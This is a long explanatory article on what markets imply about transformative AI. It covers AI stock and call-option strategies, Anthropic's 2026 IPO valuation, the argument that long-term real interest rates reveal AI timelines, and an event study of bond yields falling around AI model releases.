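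Eden doubted that anyone could identify the winners. Eden argued that under almost any AGI scenario, growth would create value in unexpected places, and a plain index fund would capture much of it. If a listed company bought a private laboratory, the fund's investors would own part of it. Companies whose shares rise also automatically make up more of the fund. The strategy still depends on growth reaching listed companies in general.

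Habryka found that too cautious. A broad fund, in his view, simply defers to the market, and he thought the market was wrong about AI. He wanted 20–40% of his money in a concentrated bet, and could accept that part falling close to zero in half of all futures. Kreutter suggested six companies as a starting point: TSMC, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, ASML and Nvidia. Mowshowitz already owned Microsoft, Google and Amazon but stayed away from TSMC because of the geopolitical risk around Taiwan. (All three guests also discussed how to prepare for higher interest rates.)

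Mowshowitz concluded that investors should concentrate on futures in which wealth still buys something. Kreutter described this as assuming that things will get weird, but not too weird. Money is useless if everyone dies, and perhaps also after a revolution or in a world of unlimited plenty. The w in the state-price formula accounts for these differences in the value of money.

Habryka also brought up an earlier list of holdings from Peter McCluskey's post *Investing for a World Transformed by AI*, which included eight semiconductor companies and various builders of solar panels and power grids. The semiconductor companies included ASML and Samsung but not Nvidia or TSMC. Kreutter thought leaving out TSMC was a serious decision, and one participant in the dialogue called Nvidia cheap.

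Habryka asked for an AI index fund, and Eden found one, which traded as IRBO. Its largest holdings included Meitu, a Chinese photo-app company, and MicroStrategy, which is mainly a way to own bitcoin. So a fund with the right label can still miss the companies its buyers have in mind. At the end Habryka sketched what he would do:

| Holding | Share of portfolio | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
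| Broad index funds | about 50% | Growth reaches listed companies |
| A technology or AI index fund | about 20% | The sector gains, and the fund holds the right companies |
| Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, Google, ASML and Amazon | 3–5% each | These six keep a large share of the profits |
| Call options, probably long-term ones on some of those shares | 2–5% | Prices rise a lot before the options expire |

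Half of the plan still relies on the market's judgment. A reader later calculated that Kreutter's six companies, weighted by size, had returned about 60% a year, while IRBO gained only 12% in 2024. Both are AI investments, and the gap between their returns comes from the choice of companies. The six are also closer to one bet than to six, since most depend on the same spending on chips and data centers.

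### Betting on a boom with call options

Kreutter held TSMC almost entirely through call options, so if a war destroyed TSMC's factories, Kreutter would lose little more than the price of the options. A few months later, *My simple AGI investment & insurance strategy* (2024) applied the idea to the whole stock market. The author bought two- to three-year options to buy stock indexes at 30–40% above their current level. The options were cheap because traders thought such a rise very unlikely. The author thought traders were ignoring a possible "slow takeoff", in which AI speeds up the economy over years rather than days.

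Suppose an index stands at 100, and a three-year option to buy it at 140 costs $3 (an invented but plausible price).

| Index when the option expires | Option pays | Multiple of the price paid |
|---|---|---|
| 140 or less | $0 | 0 |
| 150 | $10 | 3.3 |
| 200 | $60 | 20 |

If the index either doubles or stays below 140, the option breaks even on average when the chance of doubling is 3/60, or 5%. A buyer who puts that chance at 10% expects to double their money on average but to lose all of it nine times out of ten. If shares rose at the pace of an ordinary good decade, the index could reach 130 in three years, and the option would still pay nothing.

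The author knew this and accepted it. Futures, which are contracts to buy later at a price fixed today, would have gained from a moderate rise, but their owner can lose far more than they put in. The options could gain value even if the economy did not change before 2027. If AI automated large parts of it only in 2030, impressive progress along the way could persuade other investors and raise the options' price before they expired. The strategy was also partly insurance, like the programmer's ticket, because the author expected a takeoff to make their own skills worthless.

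The author also had a more unusual reason. They saw a strong chance of a future in which fairly simple methods keep AI under human control, AI systems respect existing property, and nobody redistributes much wealth. They doubted that all three would come true, but if they did, an early investor's share of the world's wealth could be worth "comically more" than it is now. That raises w so much that the option could be attractive even to someone who thought a takeoff unlikely.

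People disagree about whether options that offer a rare, large payoff for a small price are a good deal. Kreutter thought that options were cheap because traders underestimated how much share prices would move. A reader of the dialogue pointed to evidence from 2013 that long-dated options of this kind lose money on average, perhaps because people who enjoy long shots bid up the price. Both could be right about different years. A person's AI timeline does little to settle this disagreement, which is about the options market.

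The author started buying the options in January 2024, and they had doubled in price by the time of the post. The author attributed part of the gain to lucky timing unrelated to AI, including announcements by the US Federal Reserve. A follow-up about 18 months later concluded that the thesis had been basically right and that only concentrated holdings of AI shares would have done better.

Two buyers with the same timeline and the same theory about why the market was wrong could have had very different results, depending on when they bought. The S&P 500 index of large US companies rose from about 4,750 at the start of January 2024 to about 5,250 at the end of March. By late November 2026 it was at about 7,214, according to Moadel (2026), *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*. An option bought in early January 2024 to buy at 40% above the index, or 6,650,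 would pay 564 points if it expired at that level. If it had cost 3% of the index, the buyer would have almost quadrupled their money. An option bought in late March on the same terms, to buy at 7,350, would expire worthless.

The January buyer could also have profited without a takeoff, because an index option pays when shares rise for any reason. A profit is therefore only weak evidence that the buyer was right about AI.

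A buyer can also be right too early. One participant in the 2023 dialogue warned, about a related trade, that an investor may lose money for years and have none left when the forecast comes true. Small mistakes can also wipe out the gains from a good bet. Habryka once ran a practice portfolio of popular stock tips from LessWrong. Its best position, a bet against the truck maker Nikola, grew to more than 60% of the total. He then stopped checking for two months, and the options expired worthless because the website did not exercise them automatically.

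### Anthropic's shares go on sale

Until 2026, ordinary investors could hardly buy shares in the companies closest to AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, and most of Google's and Microsoft's business was in other areas. In the 2023 dialogue, Habryka asked about buying private shares from employees. Mowshowitz guessed that the shares would be cheap, if anyone could get them, but he preferred not to buy them for ethical reasons, because doing so might help a laboratory raise money or hire.

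The shares then became much more valuable. Fortune reported in February 2026 that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) puts the valuation after that funding round at $965 billion. Existing owners did not gain the whole difference, because each figure includes the money just raised. Terrats counts only a handful of venture capital firms among the winners, four of which held stakes worth more than ten times what they had paid. Members of the public could not easily invest alongside them, even if their AI timelines were exactly right.

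That changed in November, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it would sell 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. The price was above the planned range of $70–78 and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. This valuation is fully diluted (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026), meaning that it counts shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees. Oreskovic calls Anthropic the first listed company whose main business is frontier AI models. SpaceX, which had listed in June, makes rockets as well as AI models. OpenAI remained private and planned to list in 2027.

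Trading began on 19 November, and the price swung widely:

| | Share price | Implied value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| Lowest price on 24 November | $75.61 | $1.4 trillion |
| 4 December | about $120 | $2.2 trillion |

The low comes from *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). The last row is based on *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), which puts Anthropic's shares 45% above the offer price. Someone who bought at the first trade was down almost a third within a week, and up about 8% ten days after that. Most of Vanguard's self-directed clients stayed out, according to *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026).

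Investors' timelines are unlikely to have lengthened and shortened enough in two weeks to explain these swings. Much of what moves AI shares has little to do with when AGI arrives. On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and Anthropic's barely moved after a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive and a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing.

To judge whether $83 is too low, a forecaster can use the calculator that Etzioni (2026) offers in *Etzioni on AI*. It has three inputs: Anthropic's revenue in 2028, its profit margin, and the price investors will pay for each dollar of profit. For example, revenue of $200 billion, a margin of 25% and a price of $30 per dollar of profit give a value of $1.5 trillion. But a buyer who wants a return of 10% a year needs the company to be worth about $1.8 trillion after two years, which takes revenue of about $240 billion at the same margin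 and price. The calculation does not include AGI, so a forecaster could expect AGI in 2029 and still think revenue will fall short of $240 billion.

Damodaran looked further ahead and valued the company at $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the offer price. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), his main assumption was revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, with a best case of $1.5 trillion and a worst case of $200 billion. Reaching $1 trillion would require revenue to grow about 37% a year for ten years from its current annual rate. If the company's value is roughly proportional to its 2036 revenue, the best case implies a value of $2.2 trillion, which was its market value on 4 December. A buyer that day would have needed to expect, on average, 2036 revenue of about $1.5 trillion, Damodaran's best case.

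Ludovic Phalippou, a finance scholar, thinks such exercises are close to meaningless for a company like this. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in five years. That is a good reason to distrust any single valuation, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to buy. The arithmetic at least shows which beliefs matter. Past listings are also a reason for caution, since Terrats notes that 11 of the 15 biggest US listings since 2006 traded below their offer price after a year.

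Transformative AI could make even Damodaran's best case look small. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 and thinks Anthropic would then have revenue of $6 trillion, about 5% of what the world economy produces now. Otherwise, the forecaster expects revenue of $500 billion. By the same rule of thumb, the company would be worth about $8.9 trillion with transformative AI and $0.7 trillion without it. The average is $2.4 trillion, which would make the December price slightly too low. Suppose a second forecaster agrees but thinks competition or taxes would take away the extra gains in half of the transformative futures. The average then falls to about $1.6 trillion, still a little above the offer price but far below the 4 December price.

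## What long-term interest rates say about the arrival of transformative AI

A forecaster who doesn't want to guess which AI company will succeed can look at government bonds, since their payments don't depend on any company's profits. In January 2023, the economics researchers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that real interest rates on long loans would be high if investors expected transformative AI, but the rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over those decades or bond investors were making a very expensive mistake.

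They preferred bonds to shares because AI could move share prices either way. Extinction would make shares worthless. Rapid growth would raise profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. They argued that the prospect of either outcome would push interest rates up.

### Why people who expect to be rich or dead save less

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) split transformative AI into two cases. In one, aligned AI does what people want and makes world output grow by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual pace. In the other, unaligned AI causes human extinction.

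Either prospect gives people less reason to save. People who expect to be far richer next year would rather spend more now, while they are comparatively poor, and people who expect to die soon have no use for savings. When many people try to save less and borrow more, borrowers have to offer lenders a higher interest rate.

To see how much higher, take someone deciding whether to lend a dollar for a year at a real rate r. Three things make next year's money worth less to them than money now. They are impatient, at a rate ρ per year. There is a chance m of extinction during the year, in which case nobody collects. And if their spending grows by g, they will be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less. Let γ be their aversion to uneven consumption, so that the value of an extra dollar falls by about γ% when their spending rises by 1%. Lending and spending are equally attractive when

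1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ ÷ (1 − m)

For small numbers, this is close to

r = ρ + m + γg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, though they usually include m in ρ. With impatience of 1%, γ = 1 and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3% if growth is an ordinary 2%, and 31% if growth is 30%. With ordinary growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate is about 8%.

Actual rates were far below the higher figures. The 30-year real rate in the United States averaged 0.7% in 2022, and both it and the 10-year rate ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Its buyers agreed to get back about £30 of purchasing power in 50 years for every £100 they lent.

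Chow and colleagues thought the efficient market hypothesis was a reasonable starting point, which implies that forecasters with short timelines should lengthen them. They said prices were most clearly inconsistent with timelines of under ten years. But they described their argument as one model among several that a forecaster should consider, and they reached no final conclusion about whether the market or these forecasters were wrong.

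Investors could also expect very capable AI without expecting explosive growth. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a study that asked economists and AI experts to imagine extremely rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, they predicted US growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. With γ = 1, the faster growth would add about one percentage point to real interest rates. Only 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement about how capable AI will be. An investor could therefore expect artificial general intelligence by 2030 and still be willing to hold a bond that yields 2%.

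### Growth, mortality and rates in the data

The economist Tyler Cowen has a "Third Law" that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong. Chow and colleagues quote it and admit to violating it, but they blame the confusion on poor measurement. Most studies calculate the real rate by subtracting expected inflation from an ordinary interest rate, but expected inflation is hard to estimate. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, including American Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), so the yield is already a real rate.

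Their first comparison covers the United States since 1999, Britain since 1985, Canada since 1991 and Australia since 1995. They compared each year's 10-year real interest rate with economic growth over the following ten years. When the real rate was one percentage point higher, growth was roughly one point higher too. By that rule, the American rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponds to growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and the British rate of −0.2% to growth of 0.7%.

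This evidence is weaker than it looks, as they acknowledge, because ten-year periods that start a year apart overlap by nine years and the four economies tend to grow together. The British data for 20-year bonds begin in 1986, so they contain fewer than two separate 20-year periods.

The 2023 paper adds a much larger sample, about 30 years of surveys in which professional forecasters predicted inflation and growth in 89 countries. The researchers took each country's 10-year interest rate and subtracted expected inflation and an allowance for the risk of government default, based on the price of default insurance, which they had for 62 countries. They report that real rates are higher where expected growth is higher, and that rates tend to rise when forecasters raise their growth predictions. The main analysis left out cases where expected growth had changed by more than half a percentage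 point between surveys, because rates are hard to measure in turbulent times. Those are also the cases most like a sudden change of mind about AI. When the researchers included them, the results had the same direction and were mostly still statistically significant.

According to Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the newest version of the paper still finds that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship. The link now looks fairly solid for growth between about 0% and 5%. Growth of 30% is far beyond the data, so applying the link there relies on theory.

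There is no such sample for extinction, so Chow and colleagues looked at how individuals behave when they expect to live longer or die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. In another study there, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them the true figures. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

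These studies support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in their future. They can't show how a shared risk would affect interest rates, and people may instead save more to prepare for a disaster they expect to survive.

### How much an uncertain arrival should move yields

Nobody is certain that growth will reach 30%, so the useful question is how far a probability should move a yield. The simplest case is a bond that will be worth almost nothing to its holder once AI has arrived, because the holder is either dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters. Investors who give this a probability p will pay only 1 − p times the ordinary price. If the bond makes a single payment in T years and would yield y without AI, then

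e^(−new yield × T) = (1 − p) × e^(−yT)

new yield = y − ln(1 − p) ÷ T

The last term is the amount that AI adds:

| Chance that AI arrives well before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

A moderate probability of transformative AI therefore has only a small effect on long-term bond yields. A 20% chance that it arrives within 30 years adds 0.7 percentage points, which is less than real yields rose in 2022 alone. Short timelines are easier to test, because a 50% chance within ten years should add about seven percentage points to a 10-year yield.

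In 2022, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts were influential when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, gave a median date of 2040 for transformative AI. By the formula, an investor who agreed would have wanted at least three extra percentage points of yield on a bond maturing in 2045. American real yields were about 1.6% at the end of 2022, so if they had included those three points, the yield without AI would have been about −1.4%. That is possible, but more likely most bond investors didn't share Cotra's forecast, or didn't think AI would make their bonds worthless.

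The formula gives the same real yield for a 20% chance of abundance as for a 20% chance of extinction, so a rise in real yields could mean that investors had become more optimistic about AI, more pessimistic, or both.

### Reasons AI could leave rates unchanged or lower them

The predicted rise in yields depends heavily on the assumption that a bond becomes worthless once AI arrives. Let w be the value to bondholders of a dollar after AI arrives, relative to a dollar at the same date without AI. The yield then rises by −ln(1 − p + pw) ÷ T. With a 50% chance of AI within 30 years (p = 0.5, T = 30), the rise is 2.3 percentage points if w is 0, about 1 point if w is 0.5, and zero if w is 1. If w is 2, as it might be for people who have lost their jobs, the yield falls by about 1.4 points. Most criticisms of the argument are reasons why w might not be close to zero.

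Faster growth might not raise interest rates if AI creates new things to buy. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker points out that growth also improves goods, as when television sets became both cheaper and better. If a future dollar buys things that nobody can buy today, people may want to save more. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could in theory keep money valuable to people however rich they become. They accept that the same could happen if people care only about how much they consume relative to others, since growth that lifts everyone equally would leave them no more satisfied. Neither objection affects the case where AI causes human extinction.

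Uncertainty about growth also lowers rates, because people save more when they might end up poor. The standard equation subtracts ½γ² times the variance of growth. If γ is 2, one extra point of expected growth adds two points to the rate, while a standard deviation of ten percentage points in yearly growth subtracts two points. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) model an economy in which long-run growth averages about 7% a year but could turn out far higher or lower. Growth five points above normal would add about five points to the interest rate if it were certain, but in their model the rate on safe loans rises by only about half a point.

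Workers who expect AI to replace them have a particular reason to save. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, included such workers in a model of the whole economy. The main result, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), is that growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* explains that the workers depend on their wages and cannot invest in risky assets, so they put more into safe ones and drive down the return. Long-term yields barely move in this model, even when companies adopt AI quickly, so an observer would wrongly conclude from calm bond markets that nobody expected AI to matter.

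Chow and colleagues anticipated a form of this objection. They replied that rich investors influence prices the most, so rates should rise even if only a small group expects to become very rich and is therefore reluctant to save. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people. But the first reply works only if the people who expect to get rich do much of the trading in safe bonds, and they may prefer to hold shares. The second is more convincing for the long run than for the first few years, when people may lose their wages before governments agree on how to share the gains. Maresca's result depends heavily on the assumption that workers can't buy risky investments. Many workers could buy an index fund, which would weaken the effect.

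An earlier model by the same economist gives the opposite result. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives. The model then divides the AI labor among households in proportion to their capital, so a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labor. Everyone saves more in advance to get a larger share, but since the total is fixed and everyone does the same, nobody ends up with a larger share.

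In this model, extra saving lowers what capital earns in production, which would normally lower interest rates too. But capital, unlike bonds, also gives a household a claim on future AI labor. To attract lenders, borrowers have to match capital's return in production and also pay extra to make up for the missing claim. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the race.

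Rates in 2026 were nothing like that. Forecasters expected the real US policy rate, the rate the central bank sets for very short loans, to be about 1%, according to the data company Haver Analytics. If the model were right, hardly any investors could have shared the AI timelines it uses, which come from Cotra and the forecasting website Metaculus. But the race depends on a fixed supply of AI labor. Companies that can build more data centers can also make more AI workers, a possibility Maresca left for later research. Blockworks reports that he sees the two papers as the two ends of the range of theoretical possibilities, which runs from 0% to 16%. The predicted rate therefore depends heavily on which workers can buy shares and what owners of capital will control.

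There is also the practical objection that few traders can hold a losing position for decades while they wait to be proved right, and their clients or employers usually judge them every year. Pension funds and insurers hold long bonds mainly because they have promised payments at distant dates, whatever they think of AI. A professional investor on LessWrong made a similar point about shares, advising people to ignore AGI unless they expected it within ten years.

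Halperin disagrees. In a podcast interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he described markets as trying to predict two, five, ten or twenty years ahead. Investors can profit from a 30-year bond without waiting 30 years, but closing the position early turns it into a bet on when other investors will change their minds.

### Real yields in 2026

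In that interview, on 31 March 2026, Halperin said the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75%. He called it the highest in 20 or 25 years, but within historical norms and far below what it would be if investors agreed with people in San Francisco about AI. He thought growth of 10% or 30% would certainly show up in interest rates, but that growth of 5%, which would still be astonishing for a rich country, would be hard to detect.

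How much belief in AI a 2.75% yield could contain depends on what the yield would be without AI, and nobody can observe that. If AI would make bonds worthless, the formula gives these answers:

| Assumed 30-year real yield without AI | Chance of AI within 30 years that would explain 2.75% |
|---|---|
| 0.7%, the average for 2022 | 46% |
| 1.6%, the level at the end of 2022 | 29% |
| 3%, from the Ramsey rule with 2% growth | none |

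The same yield is therefore compatible with nearly even odds of transformative AI or with no chance of it. It would fit Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation if yields without AI were about 0.4%. The Ramsey rule doesn't resolve this, because with the usual parameter values it predicts a yield higher than the actual one even without AI. Ten-year yields are better evidence of whether investors expect AI within ten years, because the same probability of AI affects them about three times as much.

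Other forces could also explain the rise since 2022. Consensus Economics, a survey company, says the US government is likely to borrow more and notes weak demand at auctions of 30-year bonds. Obstfeld, an economist at the Peterson Institute, lists government deficits, geopolitical tension, reduced global trade and productivity gains from AI as possible reasons for real rates to stay higher. Aging populations and strong demand for safe assets may still be pulling rates down. The 2.75% reflects all these forces combined, and AI's contribution could be positive or negative.

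AI companies' borrowing also raises interest rates, whether or not their products prove transformative. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022. Wachter and Wachter put the forecast for 2026 at $755 billion, or 2.4% of the US economy. Halperin cited a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion and thought such borrowing was probably already pushing up rates. The Kenan Institute notes in *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026) that real rates were also quite high during the internet boom of the mid-to-late 1990s. That boom raised productivity but fell far short of an industrial revolution.

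Some professional investors think AI is more likely to lower yields. The bond manager PIMCO suggests that AI could lead people to save more as a precaution and make government debt look safer, because growth would bring in more tax. If enough bond traders agree, they will buy bonds on good news about AI, and yields will fall as confidence in AI rises. Andrews and Farboodi did find that US yields tended to fall around major AI model releases.

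The original argument is therefore strongest against the belief that growth of 30% or extinction is likely within about ten years. If most bond investors held that belief, yields would probably be several points higher, unless saving by worried workers cancelled the effect. Yields are much weaker evidence about the next 30 years, and we can learn very little from them about when AI will match human abilities.

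### Selling long bonds

Chow and colleagues describe two ways to act on a belief that the market is wrong about AI. A donor can borrow long-term at a low fixed rate and spend the money now, for instance on AI safety. An investor can bet that rates will rise. The researchers estimated that the US government bond market alone would offer at least $1 trillion in profit if investors were wrong about AI.

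The simplest bet is to short a long-term bond. A bond that pays $100 of today's purchasing power in 30 years costs about $44 at a real yield of 2.75%. If the yield jumps to 4.75%, the price falls to about $25 and the short seller gains $19. If the yield instead drops to 1.75%, the price rises to about $59 and the short seller loses $15. A homeowner with a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage has a milder version of the same position, because they keep paying the old rate when rates rise.

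An investor can be right about AI and still lose money on this trade. Yields may fall for a few years first, and a short seller who can't meet a margin call has to buy the bond back at a loss. AI may also arrive on schedule but lower rates, as in Maresca's second model. Shorting ordinary bonds adds another risk because their yields include expected inflation. Blockworks reports that Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to lower prices in the long term. If investors came to agree, expected inflation could fall by more than real rates rose, and ordinary bonds would rise in price.

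The return from shorting long-term bonds also depends on which kind of transformative AI arrives. In the extinction case, a short seller benefits only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. Borrowing and spending works better, because the borrower has already enjoyed the money and nobody is left to collect the debt. In the growth case, the short sale is the opposite of a hedge, because it pays off when everyone is getting richer and the profit matters less to the investor. An investor who mainly fears losing their job to AI might do better to buy long-term bonds, particularly if other workers are about to do the same.

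So far the trade has made money. At the end of 2022, when the yield was 1.6%, a single-payment, inflation-linked bond with 30 years to run cost about $62 per $100. By the end of March 2026, the yield was 2.75% and the bond was worth about $48 after adjusting for inflation. Shorting it would have gained about 22% of the sale price, before fees and interest. But Halperin, who had argued that anyone who thought the market was wrong about AI should make this trade, said that rates had probably risen since the pandemic because of monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

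## How bond yields moved when new AI models were released

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT and Cornell, found that bond yields fell when new AI models were released. Some economists study how interest rates change around AI news because so much besides AI affects their level. If investors think AI could transform the economy, a surprisingly good model should change what they will pay for a 30-year government bond. The fall in yields is the opposite of what we would expect under the theory that the prospect of rapid growth or extinction raises real rates.

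### How the event study works

Economists call this method an event study. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi proceed in four steps:

1. **Choose the dates.** They took major releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the four laboratories most consistently near the top of a public leaderboard. The period runs from ChatGPT's debut in November 2022 to December 2025 and contains 30 release dates, 16 of them in 2025.
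2. **Measure the change in yields.** If the 10-year yield is 4.30% fifteen trading days before a release and 4.18% fifteen trading days after it, the yield has fallen by 12 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). They also tried a wider window of thirty trading days, about six weeks, on each side.
3. **Combine the releases.** The windows overlap so much that an average trading day in 2025 falls within almost four of the wider ones. A regression therefore estimates a separate effect for each day before or after a release, and adds the effects together when windows overlap.
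4. **Compare with other dates.** A computer picks random dates, as many in each year as there were releases, and repeats the calculation. It does this 5,000 times. If 100 of the random sets show a fall at least as large as the real one, that is 2% of them. Doubling this, to allow for equally extreme rises, gives a p-value of 0.04.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. The usual formulas for it are unreliable with only 30 events, so the researchers compared the releases with random dates. This method assumes that releases fall at random within a year, which would be wrong if one laboratory's release prompted another's. The researchers therefore added a second test that keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This preserves any clustering of releases, but it needs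 many months of later data, so they left out releases after 7 July 2025.

### Falling yields in 2025 and 2026

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) reported in *Pricing Transformative AI* that yields on US government bonds fell by more than 12 basis points on average when new AI models were released. The first version of the paper covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024, including some for models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The September 2025 version gives a median fall of more than 10 basis points for most maturities. The evidence was strongest for bonds of 10 to 30 years, and yields were still lower three weeks after a release.

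Bond prices rose, although MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* says in places that they fell. A 12-basis-point fall in yield raises the price of a single-payment 10-year bond by about 1.2%, and of a 30-year bond by about 3.7%.

In the 2026 version, the average fall again exceeds ten basis points at some maturities, and it lasts for six weeks after the release. The larger sample also let Andrews and Farboodi separate good news about AI progress from bad. They used a question on Metaculus about when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on several tests of knowledge. Around 17 releases the median forecast moved earlier, and around 13 it moved later. The table gives p-values adjusted for the fact that the researchers tested many maturities at once:

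| Test and window | All 30 releases | 17 "faster" releases | 13 "slower" releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates, 15 days each side | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Random dates, 30 days each side | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Sliding yields, 15 days each side | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Sliding yields, 30 days each side | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

Yields fell mainly around the "faster" releases, and the evidence is much stronger for the shorter window. A clear result in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, but the researchers also compared individual releases. The more a release brought the Metaculus date forward, the more yields tended to fall. For 10-year inflation-protected bonds, the rank correlation was 0.61 in the shorter window (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). In the wider window it was 0.22, which could easily be chance.

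Andrews and Farboodi's interpretation changed more than their main finding. In July 2025 they suggested that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI* (2025) estimated that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.04 to 0.2 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme transformation by 0.2 points. Andrews and Farboodi doubted that disappointing technology was the reason, because Metaculus forecasters were mostly expecting faster progress. By July 2026 they treated lower growth as one of several possible explanations, including some in which investors expect AI to raise growth, and said their data could not show which was right.

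### Why good AI news might lower yields

Each explanation makes predictions about other prices as well:

| Explanation | What else should happen | What Andrews and Farboodi found |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect lower growth | Real yields fall | They fell |
| Extinction or unlimited abundance seems less likely | Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds gain by the same percentage | Ordinary bonds gained more at long maturities |
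| Growth seems more uncertain | Interest rates for distant years fall most | No such pattern |
| Workers save because they fear losing their jobs | Safe bonds gain relative to risky assets | No clear sign in shares or corporate bonds |
| US government debt seems safer | Insurance against a US default gets cheaper | No clear change |

Either extreme outcome would make both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds worthless to their holders, so a lower chance of it should raise both prices by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged. But at maturities of nine years or more, ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones. A lower chance of extreme outcomes is therefore at most part of the explanation. The change in the ratio also suggests that investors expected less inflation in the long run.

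Uncertainty about the growth rate should affect interest rates for distant years most, because the range of possible incomes widens every year and leads people to save more. The researchers looked at rates for periods between 10 and 20 years ahead and found that they had all fallen by about the same amount.

The remaining explanations are harder to separate. In Maresca's model, worried workers buy safe assets, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%, according to Marginal Revolution. That should lower share prices, but good AI news also raises expected profits. The two effects could cancel, which would explain why neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia moved much. PIMCO favours this explanation, partly because current share prices suggest that a small group of owners will receive most of the gains. The economist Ricardo Caballero's version replaces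 the worried workers with already wealthy people who get richer from AI and save much of what they gain.

### The government as a bet on growth

Kung and Paron give the most optimistic account in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay they wrote with the economist Hanno Lustig. They argue that the US government repays its debts out of tax revenue, which rises with growth much faster than its spending does. They cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. On this view, bondholders are betting on productivity, and they accept a lower yield after good news about AI because it makes repayment more secure.

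They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the market value of the government's debt, about $32 trillion, by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 70 basis points, though elsewhere the essay puts the fall in yields at 101. They measured a fall of 9 basis points in the 10-year yield over fifteen days around 17 releases. At 70 basis points per 0.1 percentage points of growth, this would mean that an average release raised expected growth by about 0.013 percentage points a year. Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, applied to much the same movement in yields with a standard value for risk aversion, implies instead that an average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points.

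Some of the evidence fits the fiscal account. PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for locking up money for a long time. That premium should shrink if the government's finances look more secure. But the price of insurance against a US default, which ought to respond most directly, showed no strong pattern. The gap between corporate and government yields also narrowed slightly around the "faster" releases and widened around the "slower" ones. If only government debt had become safer, the gap should have widened around the "faster" releases. AI news might have made companies look safer too, so this evidence is not decisive.

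The explanation also depends on what Congress does. Kung and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. A government that expects an AI boom could cut taxes too, or spend the money on people who have lost their jobs, and bondholders would be no better off.

### Open and closed models

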